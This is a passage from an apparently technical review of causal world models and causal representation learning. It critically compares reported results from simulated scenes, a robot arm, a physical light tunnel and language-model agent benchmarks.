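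| Test | Causal variables | What the researchers supplied | Comparison without causal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | For example, 12 inputs and 10 outputs | Every variable, with no hidden causes | World models in which any input can affect any output |
| Simulated scenes | 3 to 129 | Images, in some cases labelled by condition | A network trained on the true values |
| Simulated robot arm | 6 joint angles | Images grouped by experimental condition | A pose estimator trained on labelled images |
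| Physical light tunnel | 5 inputs | Images and sensor readings, plus hints that vary by method | A network trained on the true values |
| Household and customer-service tasks | States of software modules | The division into modules and, in one version, the true graph | A language model alone, or one that predicts from past sequences |

### Synthetic data and simulated control

In *Boosting Efficiency in Task-Agnostic Exploration through Causal Knowledge*, Yang, Huang and colleagues test whether a causal graph lets an agent learn a world model from less data. Their agent explores without a goal and earns a reward for transitions that surprise it and improve its model. It periodically runs statistical independence tests to find which variables influence which, then predicts each variable from that variable's direct causes alone.

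On random graphs, the agent predicted better from less data than two non-causal explorers, Curiosity and Plan2Explore. Its advantage grew as the graphs became larger and sparser. This result is unsurprising because a model that ignores irrelevant inputs has less to learn. Yang and colleagues chose sparse graphs to show the method's strengths, and the agent could observe every relevant variable.

They then applied the method to a simulated road junction, where an agent learned to control the traffic lights using only its world model. Vehicles spent an average of 7.2 seconds approaching the junction, compared with 10.9 seconds under the policy learned from Curiosity's model and 7.6 under a policy trained in the simulator itself. Another method, which looked only for the causal effects of actions and collected data at random, averaged 12.5 seconds, so some causal knowledge does not guarantee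 a better model. In simulated robots with up to hundreds of state and action dimensions, the causal agent again had the lowest prediction errors, but it received the state variables directly rather than having to extract them from images.

Song and Cai use synthetic data to isolate the effect of a hidden common cause. As they raised its strength from 0 to 1, the mean squared error of a sequence model rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed at 0.040. In a separate test, the causal model's advantage fell by about half when the observed action revealed more about the hidden cause. These experiments confirm that the mechanism in their theorem can have a large effect in a system built to contain it.

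### Simulated scenes and robots

Learning the variables from images is much harder. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built 24 kinds of simulated scene, including falling objects, people indoors, robots at work and city traffic. The software that draws the scenes also records the true value of every variable, so they could check what each method had learned.

Their main score pairs each true variable with a different learned one and averages the strength of the correlations. A perfect method scores 1. The rotated mixtures of door angle and light level from the earlier example would score 0.71. A second score measures how well all the learned variables together predict the true ones, even if they are mixed. The averages over three physics scenes were:

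| Method | Separate variables | All variables together |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four causal methods retained most of the information but failed to separate the variables. Two of those three, Contrastive Learning and Multiview, are designed to recover only groups of variables, so their low scores in the first column are expected. That column is still the relevant one for an agent that needs to repair one mechanism without changing the others. On video of a falling object and of a robot, five methods designed for sequences scored only 0.17 to 0.25.

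The scenes violated some of the methods' assumptions, which partly explains the failures. Sufficient Change, for example, needs at least 2n + 1 different conditions if n variables change between them, but the physics scenes had only four. Its score improved clearly when Chen and colleagues generated a scene with enough conditions. Labeling the conditions wrongly did more harm than having too few, and in one test it made the method's predictions far worse than always guessing the average. An agent could make this mistake if it misjudged when a change had happened and assigned its records to the wrong condition.

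Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, report better results on a narrower problem. Their method has to recover the six joint angles of a simulated robot arm from two camera views. In the first experiment the data met all the theory's conditions. Each intervention affected a single joint, for instance, and the frames were independent of one another. The comparison is with RoboPEPP, a pose estimator that learns from labelled images. Converted from squared radians to degrees, the typical errors were:

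| Method | Share of training poses with labels | Typical error per joint |
|---|---|---|
| Causal method | None | 19° |
| RoboPEPP | 1% | 22° |
| RoboPEPP | 5% | 16° |
| RoboPEPP | 10% | 13° |
| RoboPEPP | 100% | 4° |

Acartürk and colleagues describe their method as comparable to RoboPEPP trained on 5 per cent of the labels, although its average error is closer to halfway between those of the 1 and 5 per cent versions. They also used 1,000 extra samples to convert the learned variables into angles, nearly as many as the roughly 1,300 labelled poses used to train the 1 per cent version. But the conversion fits only a scale and an offset for each joint, so it probably needs far fewer samples.

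A second experiment used continuous video, in which successive frames resembled each other and moving one joint also moved others slightly. Here the method was used only to group the joint angles into one block of variables, not to separate them. The block explained 61 per cent of the variation in the angles, compared with 23 per cent without the causal part of the training objective. An agent could use such a block to tell how the arm is positioned, but not to identify directly which joint had stopped responding.

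Handling objects adds another problem because causal links change during the task. A block on a table doesn't move with the robot's hand until the gripper closes on it, and a loose grip transmits less force than a firm one. *WhatIf* (2026) argues that existing causal world models cannot yet compute how an intervention in a manipulation task changes both which causal links exist and how strong they are. The physical robots discussed earlier, which handled cables and inspected gauges, used world models without an explicit causal graph.

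### A physical test with known causes

The true causal variables in real equipment are usually unknown. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoid this problem by using a light tunnel, a box with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. The experimenters set five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarizing filters. Each method tested receives the images, and in some tests other sensor readings, and has to recover the inputs.

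The physics is simple. For filter angles θ₁ and θ₂, the share of light that gets through is proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where β₀ is a small constant for the light that always leaks through. Filters at 10° and 40° therefore dim the light exactly as much as filters at 50° and 80°. Reflections from the filter frames still distinguish the two settings, so every combination of inputs gives a different image. A network trained on the true values could reliably read all five inputs from new images.

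Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. They also ran each method on simulated data, which were generated from the same inputs and look much like the real data but contain no noise.

| Method | Extra information it receives | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL | Separate batches, each with an intervention on one input | Correlation with the true inputs 0.29 | 0.89 |
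| Multiview CRL | Images and sensor readings, grouped into four views | Recovers the colours but not the filter angles | No clear improvement |
| CITRIS | Which input an intervention changed at each step | Share of variation explained 0.09 | 0.12 |

All three failed to recover the inputs consistently. Contrastive CRL returned very different causal graphs each time it started from new random weights. Its success on the simulated data suggests that noise is the problem. The method assumes that the same inputs always produce the same image, but the real lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds its own noise.

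The failures of the other two methods are harder to explain because they also occurred in simulation. Multiview CRL had sensors that measured the filter angles almost perfectly, but the network that processes its images did not learn them. The same architecture could learn the angles from labels, so the problem was the training objective or procedure, not the images or the architecture. CITRIS has several interacting parts, and Gamella and colleagues could not determine which one failed.

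To rule out mistakes of their own, they reproduced the methods' original synthetic results, tried many settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods. They left out a step that CITRIS normally uses to select its best model, because that step requires the true inputs. This may have lowered CITRIS's score, but an agent in the field would not have the true inputs either.

A correction published after discussions with the researcher Francesco Locatello and colleagues clarifies that different inputs always produce different images and fixes a statement about the score for Multiview CRL. The main finding stands, and it concerns how well the methods cope with real images, since a computer program chose the inputs according to an artificial causal graph. Success would also have been weaker evidence than failure, because most real environments are more complicated than a lamp and two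 filters.

### Easier tasks in the tunnel, and biological data

Several later papers use the light tunnel for problems in which the variables are already given. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) tests methods for tracing a fault to its cause among 38 variables joined by 57 arrows. When the cause was among the observed variables, the paper's method scored 88 per cent and a competitor scored 100. When the cause was hidden, a method had to identify all the variables that the cause directly affected. The paper's method then scored 87 per cent, the best competitor scored 73, and the method that had scored 100 fell by 50 points.

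Finding the arrows is still difficult even when the variables are measured. In *CausalArena* (2026), a standard method called GIES used data with and without interventions and found 72 per cent of the tunnel's 57 arrows, but only 42 per cent of the arrows it drew were correct. Its graph needed 71 corrections, more than the 57 an empty graph would need. Another method found only 26 per cent of the true arrows, though 79 per cent of those it drew were correct. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results in the tunnel from a model trained to find arrows using only synthetic examples.

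The same division appears in biological tests. The protein test by Perry and colleagues started from measurements of each protein. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, work with real ecological video, where the variables have to be learned. They treat each learned variable as a measurement of a true one and test whether it also measures anything else. This test assesses a learned representation but doesn't show that an agent could act on it.

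### Causal models for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can consult a causal world model before it acts. *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2025) describes one built on BISCUIT, which learns variables from images and logged actions. The language model proposes an action in words, the causal model predicts the next state, and a further component describes that state in words. The agent can repeat this to compare several futures. A small set of labelled examples links the learned variables to words.

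The combined system planned better than agents that used only a language model, especially when plans were long. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the causal structure, because the combined system also had a simulator trained on the environment. A non-causal simulator with the same training might have helped just as much. Gkountouras and colleagues also describe their environments as simple.

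Song and Cai's experiments include more comparisons. Their system, Causal Compose, treats an agent's environment as a set of modules, such as payment and delivery. It records how other modules respond when the agent acts in one of them and builds a causal graph from the responses that recur. Before each action it checks the prerequisites and predicts the effects, and it has the agent revise actions that conflict with the graph. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on two customer-service domains from τ-bench:

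| Version | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.79% | 38.10% | 18.19% |
| Sequence model | 37.31% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| Correlation model | 35.07% | 43.94% | 21.86% |
| True causal graph | 42.54% | 52.38% | 23.81% |
| Causal Compose | 49.55% | 54.86% | 39.05% |

The causal model beat the sequence model by 12 points on ALFWorld and 22 on retail tasks. These margins overstate the benefit of causal structure, because in both cases the agent did better with no world model than with the sequence model. The causal model's lead over the best non-causal version in the table is about 8 points on ALFWorld and 11 on retail tasks.

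An agent with only the true graph completed just one more of ALFWorld's 134 tasks than an agent with no world model. In the airline domain, it did worse than an agent with the sequence model. Causal Compose beats the true graph alone everywhere, although its own graph can at best be equally accurate, so much of the gain must come from how the system uses the graph. For example, an agent that knows payment affects delivery still has to remember this at the right moment.

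A separate test on τ-bench supports this explanation. When Song and Cai highlighted the current goal without changing the graphs, success rose from 45 to 75 per cent with the true graph and from 45 to 60 per cent with a discovered graph. This comparison did not include an agent with a highlighted goal and no graph, so the highlighting might have helped even without causal information.

Song and Cai caution that results without confidence intervals are targeted diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. Each version was tested on 134 ALFWorld tasks, so the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 6 points if the runs are independent. Causal Compose's lead over the sequence model is about two standard errors, and its lead over the version with no world model is little more than one. Its success rate of 49.55 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks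 out of 134, unlike the other ALFWorld figures, so it may be an average over several runs. Many of the τ-bench scores are multiples of 1/21, which would fit a sample of only 21 tasks, where a single task changes the score by nearly 5 points.

The gains were small on two other benchmarks. In APIBank, which tests the use of software tools, the true graph raised the success rate from 3.6 to 5.7 per cent. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the score rose from 14.8 to 17.7, though the agent also needed 42 per cent fewer calls to the language model.

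### Large world models without explicit causal structure

None of these tests compares a causal model with a large world model trained on varied data. Song and Cai's sequence model, for example, is a language model instructed to predict from past records. A stronger comparison would use a model trained on so many different situations that only regularities common to all of them reduced its prediction error. Such a model might adapt well to change without a designer choosing variables or drawing a graph.

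Two results from 2025 make it plausible that causal world models can work outside simple settings. The third version of Dreamer learned more than 150 control tasks with a single configuration. V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple pick-and-place movements for robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. Neither system has a built-in causal graph, and Kori and Russo note that Dreamer's learned states need not have a causal meaning.

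The earlier comparison of models with and without an explicit graph also supports this view, at least for models that observe the whole environment. The theorems of Richens and his co-authors are compatible with it, since an agent may acquire causal knowledge in training without anyone building that knowledge in.

The Dreamer and V-JEPA 2 results are weaker evidence that a model still works when the mechanisms in its environment change. Dreamer trains from scratch on each task, so its results show that one algorithm can learn many environments but don't show whether a trained agent copes when its environment changes. When V-JEPA 2 is used in a new laboratory, the surroundings look different, but grippers and gravity work as before. V-JEPA 2 had a lower prediction error when a ball fell through a solid platform than when it landed on one. *World Models* describes a continuing debate over whether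 video generators that take text instructions count as world models.

Hidden common causes are the main theoretical objection. The robot that learned from operators who could see the guard would still be wrong about its own presses after a billion recorded passes. *WhatIf* similarly notes that, with robot data, the usual training objective doesn't require a model to separate physical mechanisms from habits of the policy that collected the data. If that policy always grasped cups by the handle, the model might never learn what happens when a cup is grasped another way.

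*WhatIf* also argues that separate forecasts for each action are not enough to compare the actions in the same situation. Suppose the button and the radio command each open the corridor door half the time. If a faulty motor causes every failure, the two always fail together and the radio is useless as a backup. If exactly one of them works on any given day, the radio always works when the button fails. The separate forecasts are the same in both cases. A model that also takes the result of the first attempt as input can learn the difference, but only if its training data include second attempts.

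An explicit graph alone doesn't remove the bias from hidden causes, because the guard may be missing from the graph too. Yang and colleagues' method, for example, assumes that there are no hidden causes. With suitable training data, a large network could also meet Kori and Russo's conditions for causal predictions. The explicit graph's remaining advantage would be that faults are easier to trace and repair, but the tests above don't compare it with a large model on those tasks.

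### Obstacles to scale

Someone or something has to choose a causal model's variables. Kori and Russo do not attempt a causal graph over pixels, because a single pixel may show a block in one frame and the table in the next. The model also has to include some relations between objects. If it omits that one block leans on another, it cannot predict that the first will fall when the second is pulled away. But adding every possible relation makes the model much larger, since even ten objects form 90 ordered pairs. Software modules come with ready-made variables, which may be why Song and Cai found their clearest gains in tasks with structured tools.

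The agent must also be able to intervene widely enough. Under the 2n + 1 rule, Sufficient Change would need 201 conditions for 100 changing variables. The theorem of Acartürk and colleagues allows interventions that affect several variables at once, but every direct cause of an affected variable must itself be affected by some intervention. In a corridor where a guard opens the door, the robot would therefore need data from interventions on both the door and the guard's schedule. The light tunnel is unusually convenient because experimenters can intervene on 32 of its 41 variables, according to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026).

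The number of possible causal graphs grows extremely fast with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 loop-free graphs, five allow 29,281 and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Knowing that causes precede effects helps, because the agent can then test each possible arrow from one time step to the next. With 41 variables there are still 1,681 such arrows, and tests with a 5 per cent false-positive rate could add about 80 false ones. More data make the tests more reliable but also slower. Yang and colleagues report that the running time of their independence tests rises so steeply with sample size that they use only the most informative data.

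Small errors in the mechanisms accumulate along causal paths and over time. If each prediction in a ten-step plan has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 per cent. In Song and Cai's synthetic tests, the sequence model's disadvantage relative to the causal model grew from 1.3 to 4.8 as the forecasts got longer. The disadvantage also tended to grow with the depth of the graph, although it was smaller at a depth of six than at a depth of one. The causal model had the true graph, so the results don't show how quickly predictions from a learned graph would become inaccurate. An agent can limit the damage by comparing each prediction with the outcome and replanning, as Causal Compose does.

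Finally, outside simulations and purpose-built apparatus, researchers usually have no correct answers to check a causal model against. *Causal Cartographer* notes that only the factual world is observable, which has confined tests of "what would have happened otherwise" to synthetic data. Simulations provide correct answers, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs use causal structures designed by people and lack natural noise such as variation between sensors, which can matter a lot, as the tunnel results show.

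A model can still be tested on an intervention that was absent from its training data. *CIDER-FM* (2026) sets up such a test in the light tunnel. The model receives ordinary measurements and data from interventions on the green and blue lights, but not the angles of the two filters. It then has to predict a sensor's reading when the experimenters change the red light. An agent could test its model in the same way by trying a new action, but it cannot run such a test in advance for changes other people might make, such as an electrician's work on the building.
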